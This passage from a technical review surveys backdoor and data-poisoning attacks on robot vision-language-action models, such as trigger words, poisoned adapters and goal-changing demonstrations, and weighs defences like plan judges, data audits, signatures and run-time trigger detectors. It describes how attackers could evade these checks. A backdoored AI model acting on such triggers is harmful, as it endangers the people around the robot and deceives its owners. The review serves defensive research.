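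MuTRAP can plant many trigger words at once, so the attacker can switch to another if someone discovers one. Al Nahian and colleagues compared triggers chosen by hand with triggers selected by an optimisation program, and tested unrelated words as a control, which the SmolVLA experiment lacked. With ten triggers chosen by hand, unrelated words set off the malicious plan in up to 71.6% of tests. With optimised triggers, the figure was at most 2.5%. Planting a trigger word can therefore make a model misbehave at other unusual words too, as may have happened with SmolVLA.

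### A poisoned adapter in ROS 2

A backdoor in a language model affects the robot only if it changes the output that controls the motors. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) showed this with ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's programs. A language model translated requests such as "move forward" into structured commands that gave the speed, turning rate and duration. The attacker published a poisoned LoRA adapter for the model and had no access to the robot's other software.

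Xie and Wei-Kocsis built two versions of the attack. One taught the model to write "turn left" in ordinary language whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The text changed as intended, but the robot usually did what the user had asked, because the software then prompted the model for a structured command, and the model based that command on the original request. The other version taught the model to produce the wrong structured command directly, and the robot turned left.

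MuTRAP works with ordinary language because its robot carries out the written plan directly. An attacker has to poison whatever output the next program uses, and its format depends on the robot.

The version with structured commands had an average ASR of about 83% across four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Here the ASR is the share of triggered requests for a different movement that made the robot turn left. More than 93% of ordinary requests still worked, compared with nearly 100% before the attack. The researchers confirmed the behaviour on a small robot car.

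The training set contained about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples, so almost 38% of it was poisoned. That proportion would be easy to notice in a shared dataset, but a user who downloads only the finished adapter never sees the examples. However, the trigger was an everyday name for the vehicle, so an owner might use it by chance and discover the fault.

As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had another language model compare each command with the user's request and block any mismatch. This reduced the attack success rate from 83% to about 20% and left normal performance largely unchanged, but it increased the delay between request and movement from under one second to eight or nine seconds. A robot travelling at one metre per second could cover eight metres before a new stop command passed the check, so stop commands should bypass it. With only four possible movements, as in this experiment,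 a few fixed rules might also check commands much faster.

### Checking a plan step by step

Longer plans are harder to check because every step can look harmless by itself. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to the table and, many steps later, serve coffee in it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for such cases. Its two lead authors also led the work on MuTRAP.

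PROTEA uses a trusted language model as a judge of the robot's plan. It first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then examines one action at a time, together with the earlier actions and the current state of the remaining objects. If the action seems safe, a second call to the language model predicts its effects and updates the state, for example to record that a cup now contains bleach. If the action seems malicious, the robot stops. A plan of 20 steps needs about 40 calls, which could be slow.

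To test it, the researchers started from 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour, sometimes with five or more innocent steps between the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a judge that reads the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
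|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA caused many more false alarms and caught almost no additional attacks. Checking one action at a time led them to flag harmless behaviour, such as walking towards a bin. If the dataset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would have stopped about 7% of the harmless ones when it read the whole plan and about 43% with PROTEA, a rate at which few people would keep using the robot.

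PROTEA helped more with three other models, which missed many attacks when they read the whole plan. Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of harmful plans that way, and Mixtral caught 53.2%. Both improved substantially with PROTEA, even on the hardest plans. The best method therefore depends on which model judges the plans. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and a current model might not need PROTEA's extra steps.

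Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on plans from a planner with a MuTRAP backdoor. The knife plan is blatant enough that even a simple judge should catch it. A careful attacker would choose a less obvious action, such as throwing away a box that contains medicine, and the judges missed the loss of important items more often than any other category. The defence also depends on an accurate description of the room, since a judge has no basis for flagging that plan if the description omits the medicine.

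## Screening data and verifying files before training

Clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor from a downloaded model, so users have good reason to keep tampered recordings and files out of training. They can compare the behaviour in each recording with its instruction. They can also check who published a file, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether opening it could run hidden code. Each check catches only some of these threats.

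### Comparing an episode with its instruction

*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents MMPF, a method for finding honest labelling mistakes in which the robot does something sensible but the instruction describes another task. For example, the instruction might be "place bottle in box" when the robot only picks the bottle up. Filters for failed or clumsy demonstrations miss such episodes because nothing is wrong with the movement.

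MMPF analyses the head-camera video, the wrist-camera video and the robot's movement data separately. A pretrained video network turns each video into a vector. Holk and colleagues train a small network on the dataset itself to do the same for the joint readings and commands. Neither network receives the instructions, so episodes with similar behaviour should get similar vectors whatever their labels.

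For each source, the method then estimates which task the episode shows. It counts the labels of the 30 most similar episodes, giving closer ones more weight, and measures how far the episode is from the average vector of each task. A task gets a high probability only if both results support it. The sources are combined as

log p(task) = r₁ log p₁(task) + r₂ log p₂(task) + r₃ log p₃(task) + constant

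where r is the reliability of a source. It is 1 if the source points to a single task and 0 if it gives every task the same probability.

In a hypothetical example with two tasks and two cameras, the probability of "pick up" is 90% based on the head camera and 40% based on the wrist camera. Their reliabilities are 0.53 and 0.03, so the wrist camera, whose predictions are close to chance, has little effect on the combined probability of 76%. If the episode is labeled "place", the method flags it and proposes "pick up".

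### What the audit found

Holk and colleagues gave 30% of the episodes in each dataset a wrong label and compared MMPF with three other methods. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall for the faulty episodes. For LIBERO, the table shows the test in which they swapped labels between similar demonstrations:

| Dataset | F1, MMPF | F1, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
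| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.6% | 79.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 98.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 91.9% | 71.6% |
| Real robot, single actions with paper or a mug | 94.3% | 79.9% |
| Real robot, bottle and mug tasks | 91.8% | 66.8% |

The simulated results may somewhat overstate how well MMPF works, because Holk and colleagues chose which labels to swap using the same video vectors that MMPF uses to find swapped labels. In the real-robot data, they swapped labels at random, which avoids this problem.

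The score for the bottle and mug tasks understates how well MMPF finds wrong labels, because it also treats episodes where the operator neglected the head camera as faults. These were about 10% of the episodes. MMPF found 99.2% of the wrong labels but only 30% of the episodes with a poor camera view. Its precision was 99.9%.

Such high precision matters when faulty episodes are rare. If 1% of the episodes in a collection the size of SmolVLA's pretraining data were poisoned, an audit that wrongly flagged 2% of the honest episodes would raise about 450 false alarms and at most 229 correct ones. Holk and colleagues tested only datasets in which 30% of the labels were wrong. With fewer errors, the neighbouring labels should be more reliable, so the audit may work just as well, but this needs testing.

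### Removing or relabelling flagged episodes

Holk and colleagues then trained SmolVLA on the simulated data and π0.5 on the real data, before and after cleaning. The table shows success rates, with a dash where they did not test an option:

| Test | No cleaning | Flagged episodes removed | Flagged episodes relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% | – |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% | – |
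| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% | – |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% | – |
| LIBERO-Object, instruction names another object in the scene | 15.0% | 30.9% | – |
| Real robot, single actions | 73.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Real robot, bottle and mug tasks | 62.5% | – | 77.5% |

Cleaning helped most where the robot needed the instruction to identify the task, as in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, by contrast, a model can often infer the task from the objects on the table. When the researchers changed the instruction but not the scene, the model grasped its usual object in 40.3% of attempts without cleaning and 14.3% with it.

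On the real robot, relabelling worked better than removal for the single actions. Relabelling added 13 successes in 80 attempts, which is unlikely to be chance, while removal added only four. Relabelling raised success at placing objects from 50% to 65%, whereas removal lowered it to 40%, probably because the model lost useful examples of the movement. Each of these percentages comes from only 20 attempts. The gain on the bottle and mug tasks was six more successes in 40 attempts, which is less certain.

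Removing an episode suspected of being poisoned is safer than relabelling it. Relabelling is appropriate only if the movement is a valid demonstration of some task. A poisoned episode with a new label would still show the attacker's movement and any trigger object.

### Which planted episodes would it flag?

Holk and colleagues did not test MMPF against deliberate poisoning. The table gives inferences from how the method works:

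| Planted episode | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot performs another task from the dataset | Flagged | The cameras and the movement data all match a different label |
| The arm holds a fixed pose throughout, under a normal instruction | Probably flagged | The episode resembles no normal demonstration of the task |
| The robot fetches an object that no instruction mentions | Uncertain | The correct task is not among the labels the method can choose from |
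| The commands are altered but the video is normal | May be missed | Both cameras support the label |
| The arm starts in a rare pose | May be missed | A small shift at the start changes little in a summary of the whole episode |
| The frames contain imperceptible changes | Probably missed | Video, movement and instruction still agree |

The poisoned SmolVLA recordings had fixed commands but ordinary camera images. Their movement data would look strange, but strange data often resembles several tasks about equally, which gives it a low reliability. The two cameras could then outweigh the movement data, the only source that shows the problem. MMPF can also flag episodes for low reliability alone, and an auditor looking for attacks should check those too.

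That dataset also contains only one task, which is a more basic problem. MMPF looks for a label that fits better than the recorded one, and here there is no other label. The auditor would have to search the instructions for the invented trigger word separately. MMPF also needs a fixed list of tasks with several episodes each, so someone must first group different wordings of the same task, and this grouping could remove an unusual word.

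GoBA's recordings, in which the arm fetches a box with a warning label, are harder to detect. If several of them have different instructions, they may be one another's nearest neighbours, and the conflicting instructions would reveal a problem. A single GoBA recording among 50 clean ones from the same scene might pass. An attacker can also run a published audit method on their own recordings and upload only those that pass.

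Other tools could cover some of these gaps. LeRobot now includes Robometer, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings. It uses the video and the instruction to estimate how far a task has progressed, and Hugging Face suggests using its progress curves to inspect datasets. A curve that never rises would reveal a motionless arm, but the curve would not reveal altered robot commands paired with a normal video, because Robometer does not use the commands in its estimate.

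### Demonstrations that look normal but teach nothing

All these checks assume that a harmful recording contains something visibly wrong. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (November 2026) is strong evidence against this assumption. It presents MUTE, a method for owners who want others to test existing models on their demonstrations but not train new ones on them. MUTE adds a faint pattern to the camera images and leaves the joint readings, instructions and actions unchanged.

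The pattern depends on the recorded movement, so a model can learn to predict the movement from the pattern instead of from the objects in the scene. In a hypothetical example, movements have a standard deviation of 1, and the scene predicts them with a typical error of 0.3 and the pattern with a typical error of 0.1. The best linear prediction gives the scene a weight of about 0.10 and the pattern a weight of about 0.89. Images from a real camera don't contain the pattern, so the prediction uses only the scene's contribution, and a movement that should be 10 cm is predicted as about 1 cm.

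An existing model never learned to use the pattern. MUTE also chooses patterns, and places in the image, to which a reference model hardly reacts. Across the three LIBERO suites in the experiments, that model's prediction error changed by at most 2%. New models trained on the altered data failed:

| Test | Success, clean data | Success, altered data |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 74.2% | 7.0% |
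| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Object | 74.4% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 85.4% | 0.4% |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 62.6% | 33.4% |
| SmolVLA, RoboTwin (two-armed tasks) | 78.4% | 17.0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 73.0% | 26.0% |
| π0, real robot, handing over a cup | 90% | 0% |
| π0, real robot, washing a dish | 60% | 0% |

The researchers trained each configuration only once, and results vary between runs. With random noise on LIBERO-Spatial, SmolVLA's success rate was 56.3%, but with noise twice as strong it was 73.8%. Variation of that size cannot explain the drops on LIBERO or the real robot, but it makes smaller differences hard to interpret.

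A user would not have noticed the alteration from the training figures. After 10,000 steps, SmolVLA's prediction error was 0.031 on altered images and 0.785 on clean ones. Anyone who tested the model on held-out episodes from the same download would have seen the lower error and concluded that training had gone well.

MMPF would probably not help either, since the movements in the altered demonstrations still match their instructions. A short trial run would help. The user trains a model on part of the download and measures its error on a few clean recordings of the same tasks from their own robot. This works against MUTE because the attack has no trigger and makes the robot fail all the time, but it would not expose a backdoor, which causes failures only when its trigger is present.

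Processing the images before training recovers some of the lost success. Converting them to grey raised the success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 7.0% to 23.4%, and reducing the number of colour levels raised it to 30.4%. Blurring raised it to only 12.2%. With a version of MUTE that does not rely on colour, the model still had no successes after the images were converted to grey. The experiments assume the user has no other demonstrations, so they do not show how much clean data would help.

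MUTE's purpose is legitimate, but someone could apply the same technique to a dataset they do not own and republish it. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* acknowledges this risk and recommends that owners label protected data, that hosting sites track where data came from, and that developers test models on clean demonstrations before using them. The altered frames aimed at world models are similarly hard to spot, because their content also looks normal. In both cases, a record of the data's origin may be more useful than inspecting the video again.

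### Hashes, signatures and contributor records

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. If someone changes a single weight or pixel, the string changes completely. Users can check whether a download is identical to the file the publisher released by computing its hash and comparing it with the publisher's value. This check offers little protection if the value is on the same page as the file, because an intruder can replace both.

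A publisher can digitally sign a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder at the hosting site cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. Users still need to get the public key from a source they trust.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. An honest publisher can unknowingly train a model on poisoned recordings and then sign the backdoored result. Signatures also make it harder for a dishonest training provider to deny having delivered a particular model.

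Dataset owners also need to know who contributed each episode. A useful record would include the contributor, the robot, the date, the original hash and every later change. If one contributor's recordings were found to be poisoned, the owner could remove all of that person's episodes and identify the models trained on them. In the community collection with 50,622 episodes from 235 people, removing an average contributor would delete about 215 episodes, or 0.4% of the data. The owner could also limit how much any one person supplies, although an attacker can evade the limit by opening several accounts.

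Ordinary processing makes these records harder to maintain. A single LeRobot command can recompress every video in a dataset, which changes the videos' hashes even though nobody has tampered with the content. Automatic labelling also changes the files. The owner should therefore sign each new version and record which software and settings produced it. Users should download a fixed version rather than the latest one, so that later changes cannot enter their training unnoticed.

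### Files and software that can run an attacker's code

A model file can be dangerous before training starts. PyTorch, which most of these models use, traditionally saves weights with pickle, a Python format that can contain code as well as numbers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* warns that a malicious pickle file posing as a model can give an attacker full control of the user's computer. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout.

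LeRobot saves trained models as safetensors files and datasets as Parquet tables with MP4 videos or images. None of these formats needs executable code. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that version 2.6 and later would load only weights by default, which blocks most of the dangerous functions in older pickle files. Users can switch this protection off, and may have to in order to load some old models. None of these measures protects against a backdoor in the weights, because a safetensors file can store poisoned weights as well as clean ones. Finding a backdoor requires scanning the trained weights.

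The software that loads model files can also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes one in a widely used library of vision networks, where opening a malicious model file could run an attacker's code. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26. The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting programme run by the security company Trend Micro, had reported it almost six months before publishing the advisory.

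NVIDIA's software for its GR00T robot models had a more serious flaw because an attacker didn't need to persuade anyone to open a file. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), one component decoded incoming data without checking it properly. Anyone who could reach the program over the network could run code with full administrator rights and didn't need a password. If the same computer held demonstrations or trained weights, an intruder could have altered them.

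NVIDIA released an update, and the advisory appeared on 20 August 2025. The next day the Zero Day Initiative (2025) reported another flaw of the same kind in the same component, which suggests the first fix was incomplete. NVIDIA fixed that flaw too, and the second advisory followed in December.

A GR00T model's name doesn't show whether a copy of its software has been fixed. For the first flaw, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists every copy of the N1 software without commit 9ca97e1 as affected. For later code-injection flaws, an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) identifies the fixed N1.5 software by commit 7f53666. A laboratory that copied the code once and never updated it may still be running a vulnerable version.

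LeRobot had a similar flaw in the feature that lets a robot use a model on another computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) reports that both computers used pickle to decode messages sent over an unauthenticated, unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could therefore take over either computer. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions up to 0.5.1 as affected.

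The status of the fix is less clear than for GR00T. MITRE's record lists no fixed version, and Hugging Face's July announcement of version 0.6.0 does not mention the flaw. In the same announcement, Hugging Face tells users who still need the older GR00T N1.5 to stay on version 0.5.1, which is affected. Those users should avoid the remote feature or restrict it to an isolated network.

Patching a software vulnerability does not repair weights or recordings that an intruder changed before the patch. After a break-in, the owner should compare those files with signed copies stored elsewhere.

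### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components used in training (model poisoning). A company that fine-tunes a downloaded base model for a high-risk robot will therefore have to consider the model's origin as well as its own recordings. The article does not prescribe a particular audit method, file format or type of signature.

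The duty applies only to some robots. AI in a physical product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Some robots could also qualify because of their use, for example in managing critical infrastructure. A hobbyist's arm that sorts Lego bricks would normally fall outside the rules. This year's amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, according to the European Parliament's summary. Whether the duty covers an industrial robot also depends on how the amended Act treats machinery, which has its own EU safety law.

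Article 15 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most robots that the article covers will probably fall under the later date.

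## Detecting a trigger while the robot runs

A model can pass every check on its files and training data and still contain a backdoor. The owner has another chance to detect it when the trigger appears, because the trigger has to change what the network computes before it can change the robot's movements. Run-time detectors look for that change. They don't need an example of the trigger, which the owner doesn't have, but they do need recordings of normal operation. Most also need the network's internal values, which the owner usually can't read if the model runs on someone else's server.

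### Why a detector for image classifiers is not enough

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a run-time detector for image classifiers. It blends each incoming image with several others and checks how much the predicted class varies. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with other digits yields many different predictions. If the 8 carries the trigger, a small square in the corner, the backdoored model predicts 7 every time, because the square survives the blending and determines the prediction regardless of the rest of the image. Predictions that vary unusually little therefore indicate a trigger. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, the detector missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

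A VLA outputs movements, so it has no class labels to compare. Its backdoor also need not produce a constant output; in a GoBA attack, for example, the movement the attacker wants changes at every step. Each blended image also requires another query of a large model while the robot waits. *TMT* left STRIP out of its real-robot test for this reason. Newer detectors use signals from inside the network instead.

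### Erasing the regions that draw attention

In each layer of the network, attention weights determine how much information each token (here, the vector for one image patch) takes from the others. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared these weights for clean and triggered images. The weights were similar in the early layers, but in the late layers attention shifted from the task objects to the trigger. Their defence, Bera, uses this shift to find the trigger and erase it from the image.

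Bera first learns what ordinary tokens look like from a sample of the robot's successful episodes. It then measures how far each new token b is from them:

distance = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

Here μ is the average ordinary token and Σ describes how the features of ordinary tokens vary. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the distance, but the same deviation in the second adds 25 because it is very unusual there.

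Bera also sorts the image tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive in the middle and late layers, and selects the group that receives the most. (Li and colleagues chose six to match the number of joints in the arm, although joints have no obvious connection to groups of image patches.) Bera masks only the tokens that are both unusual and in that group. A mug the robot has to grasp draws attention but looks ordinary, so it should stay in the image. A small network trained to fill in missing parts of images then redraws the masked patches, and the VLA receives the repaired image.

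Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a model for grasping with robotic hands. The four tasks included picking up a drink can and shaking hands, with 30 trials per setting. Bera reduced the share of triggered trials in which the robot carried out the attacker's unsafe action, such as hitting a teddy bear, from 90–97% to 3–13%. Task success without the trigger fell by at most one trial in 30.

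The robot sometimes failed its task even when the unsafe action was prevented. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed its instructed task in 74% of triggered trials, compared with 86% of clean ones. With the best of six older methods, the figure was 34%. Finding unusual tokens contributed most to Bera's results. Selecting tokens at random instead cut the average of normal success and resistance to the attack from 87.5% to 57.5%. Blanking the suspicious patches instead of redrawing them lowered it to 68.3%.

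The trigger in the main test was a checkerboard that covered a tenth of the camera's view. The researchers poisoned 30% of the training data, while most of the attacks on VLAs poisoned 10% or less of theirs. A red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene, was harder to remove than the checkerboard.

### Watching uncertainty across the image

Bera checks tokens for unusual features. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, a team that overlaps with Bera's, use a measure of how uncertain the model is about each patch. At every layer, their detector feeds the patch's internal vector into the part of the language model that normally scores possible next words. It adds up the exponentials of these scores to get the total evidence E, and computes

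uncertainty = V ∕ (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. In an ordinary scene, some patches have much more evidence than others. In an invented example, one patch has E = V and another has E = 3V, so their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, the uncertainties become 0.08 and 0.03, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05. Fu and colleagues observed this kind of levelling in models with BadVLA and in models with INFUSE, the attack built to survive fine-tuning. TrustVLA combines it with two related signs into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set on clean episodes.

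After an alarm, TrustVLA tries to locate the trigger. It selects small regions that gain attention in the late layers, covers each one temporarily and recomputes the score. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, that region probably contains the trigger, so TrustVLA fills it in from the surrounding pixels and queries the model again. If no region of up to 16 patches (about 6% of the image) has this effect, the system switches to a fail-safe mode. In a separate test of the components, masking by attention alone, without the covering test, restored 74% of triggered tasks, compared with 88.4% for the full method.

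The main results come from OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites, with 500 rollouts per suite and condition. The success rates are averages over the suites:

| Backdoor | Triggered rollouts detected | False alarms on clean rollouts | Success with trigger, no defence | Success with trigger, TrustVLA | Success without trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 1,989 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 90.2% | 97.0% |
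| INFUSE | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 93.7% | 95.7% |

When Fu and colleagues gave the system the exact location of BadVLA's trigger, task success with the trigger present rose to 96.1%, so most of the lost tasks come from masking the wrong region. On ordinary frames, the monitoring adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to a query that takes a little over 100 milliseconds.

TrustVLA was also tested on a real arm running π0.5 with a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple block. With the trigger present, the arm succeeded in only 1 of 30 attempts at each of two tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for the stacking. Without the trigger, the same model succeeded 17 and 28 times, respectively.

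The detector needs enough clean examples. In a small test on recorded features, it raised false alarms in 17% of cases with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40. Fu and colleagues also trained two BadVLA models to make triggered images look normal to TrustVLA, which still detected all 50 triggered rollouts of each model. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker would try more than two versions. Their claims cover only visual triggers in a compact region, and exclude word triggers and any trigger that the system can't separate from the objects the robot needs.

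### Searching only outside the task area

A factory robot often does the same job in the same place for months, so it is easier to tell which parts of the image matter. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses clean demonstrations to separate the task objects from the rest of the workspace. Its defence looks for regions outside the task area that attract the policy's attention, and replaces the pixels there before the policy receives the image.

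Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on two industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. They attacked a visuomotor policy, which turns camera images into movements, rather than a VLA. With five poisoned demonstrations and an ordinary workshop object as the trigger, the arm dropped the part it was carrying in 8 to 10 of 10 rollouts, depending on the task and robot. With the defence running, the arm completed a screw-sorting task in all five triggered rollouts, but the attack also succeeded in one of them. They do not explain how both happened in the same rollout, though the arm may have dropped a screw and picked it up again. When they fine-tuned on clean data instead, as a comparison, the arm failed the task in all five rollouts.

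The defence hardly slowed production. On a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it. Five rollouts are too few to estimate how reliable the protection is. An attacker can also avoid the defence by putting the trigger on the robot's arm or on a part it handles, because the defence deliberately leaves those areas of the image unchanged.

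### Learning what normal computation looks like

*TMT* assumes less about the trigger. Its detector learns the model's normal internal behavior from trigger-free rollouts and raises an alarm when that behavior changes. The detector has two branches, each with its own small network.

The token branch examines the tokens as they enter the backbone. It applies π0's flow matching to the model's inputs instead of its movements, and learns to predict ε − X from a blend of ordinary tokens X and random noise ε. At run time it receives the tokens without any noise. Since the noise averages to zero, the best prediction is −X, and the score is

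score = average of (X + prediction)²

If a token has the value 0.80, the network's target is −0.80. A prediction of −0.78 gives a squared error of 0.0004, while a prediction of −0.30 gives 0.25. A network trained on ordinary scenes should make larger errors on unfamiliar ones, but this is not guaranteed. The network could learn to reverse the sign of any input, in which case it would make no errors on unfamiliar scenes either and would detect nothing.

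The transition branch predicts how the tokens change from one backbone layer to the next. A triggered scene may look ordinary when it enters the backbone, but the backdoor has to alter the computation to produce a different movement. TMT monitors only the pair of neighbouring layers where the backdoor is most visible. To choose the pair, it needs an earlier rollout on a familiar task that the token branch flagged and that also showed unusual changes between layers. Nobody has to confirm that the rollout involved an attack, since TMT relies on its own scores. Once the pair is chosen, either branch can raise the alarm.

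### The comparison on unseen tasks

A robot in a home or warehouse will perform tasks that were not in its detector's clean recordings. To test detectors on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers used backdoored OpenVLA-OFT models on LIBERO-10, trained each detector on clean rollouts from three tasks, and tested it on others. Each cell below gives the share of triggered rollouts that the detector caught, followed by its false-rejection rate (the share of trigger-free rollouts that it flagged). The researchers adapted STRIP, ReDiffuser and FIPER to detect triggers. ReDiffuser and FIPER are methods for detecting unusual situations or ordinary failures.

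| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.43% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18% / 50.86% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4% | 15.14% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.71% | 5.14% / 1.14% | 26% / 0% |
| STRIP | 22.57% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0.8% / 2% |

TMT was clearly the best detector for GoBA and DropVLA, while three methods caught every BadVLA rollout. TrustVLA raised an alarm in 18% of GoBA's triggered rollouts and about half of the clean ones, so an alarm was evidence against an attack. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, reported no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of the difference. When the researchers gave TrustVLA clean rollouts from all the tasks, it still rejected 22.2% of them and caught only 18.6% of GoBA's triggered rollouts. GoBA's trigger, the object the robot picks up,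 is also close to the case Fu and colleagues excluded.

*TMT* describes the comparison as post hoc, meaning that the researchers did not fix the procedure in advance, so earlier results could have influenced their choices. They also adapted the competing methods themselves, and those methods' developers might have gotten better results from them.

The need for an earlier incident is a more serious limitation. The token branch alone caught 95.4% of GoBA's rollouts and all of DropVLA's on familiar tasks, but only 0.57% and 15.2% on unseen tasks, where nearly all of TMT's success came from the transition branch. The results for unseen tasks therefore apply to a robot on which the backdoor has already appeared once, during a familiar task. If the trigger first appears during an unfamiliar task, only the token branch is usable, and it would almost certainly miss GoBA.

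TMT's perfect result against GoBA on a real arm adds little evidence that it is a strong detector. The test covered two unseen tasks, with 30 rollouts per task, and RND, a much simpler method that measures how novel the robot's state is, also made no mistakes. RND had caught just 0.57% of GoBA's rollouts in simulation, so the real-arm test doesn't separate strong detectors from weak ones. Even with no false alarms in 60 clean rollouts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

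### Why a wrong goal is harder to see than a broken movement

BadVLA's trigger disrupts both the image features and the movements, which makes it easier to detect. TMT, TrustVLA and ReDiffuser all flagged it at the first query in which it was visible.

A robot under a GoBA attack does nothing unusual at any single moment. It approaches a box, closes the gripper, lifts and carries as it does in normal work, and each movement fits the camera image. The behaviour is wrong only because the robot was asked for soup. A detector that has learned what competent movements look like will therefore classify these as normal. This is probably why ReDiffuser's detection rate fell from 100% on BadVLA to 15% on GoBA.

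Unfamiliar tasks make the problem worse, because they also bring new objects and new arm paths. RND rejected 37% of the clean rollouts in the GoBA test, many more than the triggered rollouts it caught. Given clean rollouts from all the tasks, it caught 85.8% of GoBA's rollouts and rejected only 3.4% of clean ones. Simple detectors can therefore catch GoBA, but they detect only that the robot is doing something other than its known tasks, not whether the user asked for it. A more direct check would compare the object in the gripper with the instruction, which neither TMT nor TrustVLA does explicitly.

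DropVLA is hard to detect for another reason. It changes a single command so that the gripper opens at the wrong time, but opening the gripper is a normal part of every pick-and-place task.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

On GoBA, STRIP had an AUC of 0.940 but caught only 4% of the triggered rollouts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered rollout gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Both results are possible because the AUC measures only the order of the scores, while an alarm depends on whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold.

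Suppose clean rollouts of the three familiar tasks score between 2 and 10, so the owner sets the threshold at 10. On the new tasks, clean rollouts score between 1 and 5 and triggered ones between 4 and 11. The detector ranks the rollouts well, since most triggered ones score higher than most clean ones, but hardly any triggered rollouts exceed 10, so it misses nearly all of them.

The results with all tasks available support this explanation. STRIP's AUC barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.949, but it now caught 80.4% of GoBA's rollouts, with 3% false rejections. STRIP had therefore already been ranking the rollouts well, and only its threshold was wrong. TMT had a milder threshold problem on DropVLA. Its AUC was 1.000, so some threshold would have separated almost all the rollouts correctly, but the one it used missed a quarter of the attacks.

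Lowering the threshold until the detector works requires examples of the attack, which an owner doesn't have. The owner can instead record clean rollouts of each new task and set the threshold again, but this takes time, and the robot is poorly protected until it is done.

### How many alarms are real?

Like poisoned episodes in a data audit, triggers should be rare, so even a modest false-rejection rate can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the same difficulty in computer networks. For robots it gives

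share of alarms that are real = p × d ∕ ( p × d + (1 − p) × f )

where p is the share of rollouts that contain a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate.

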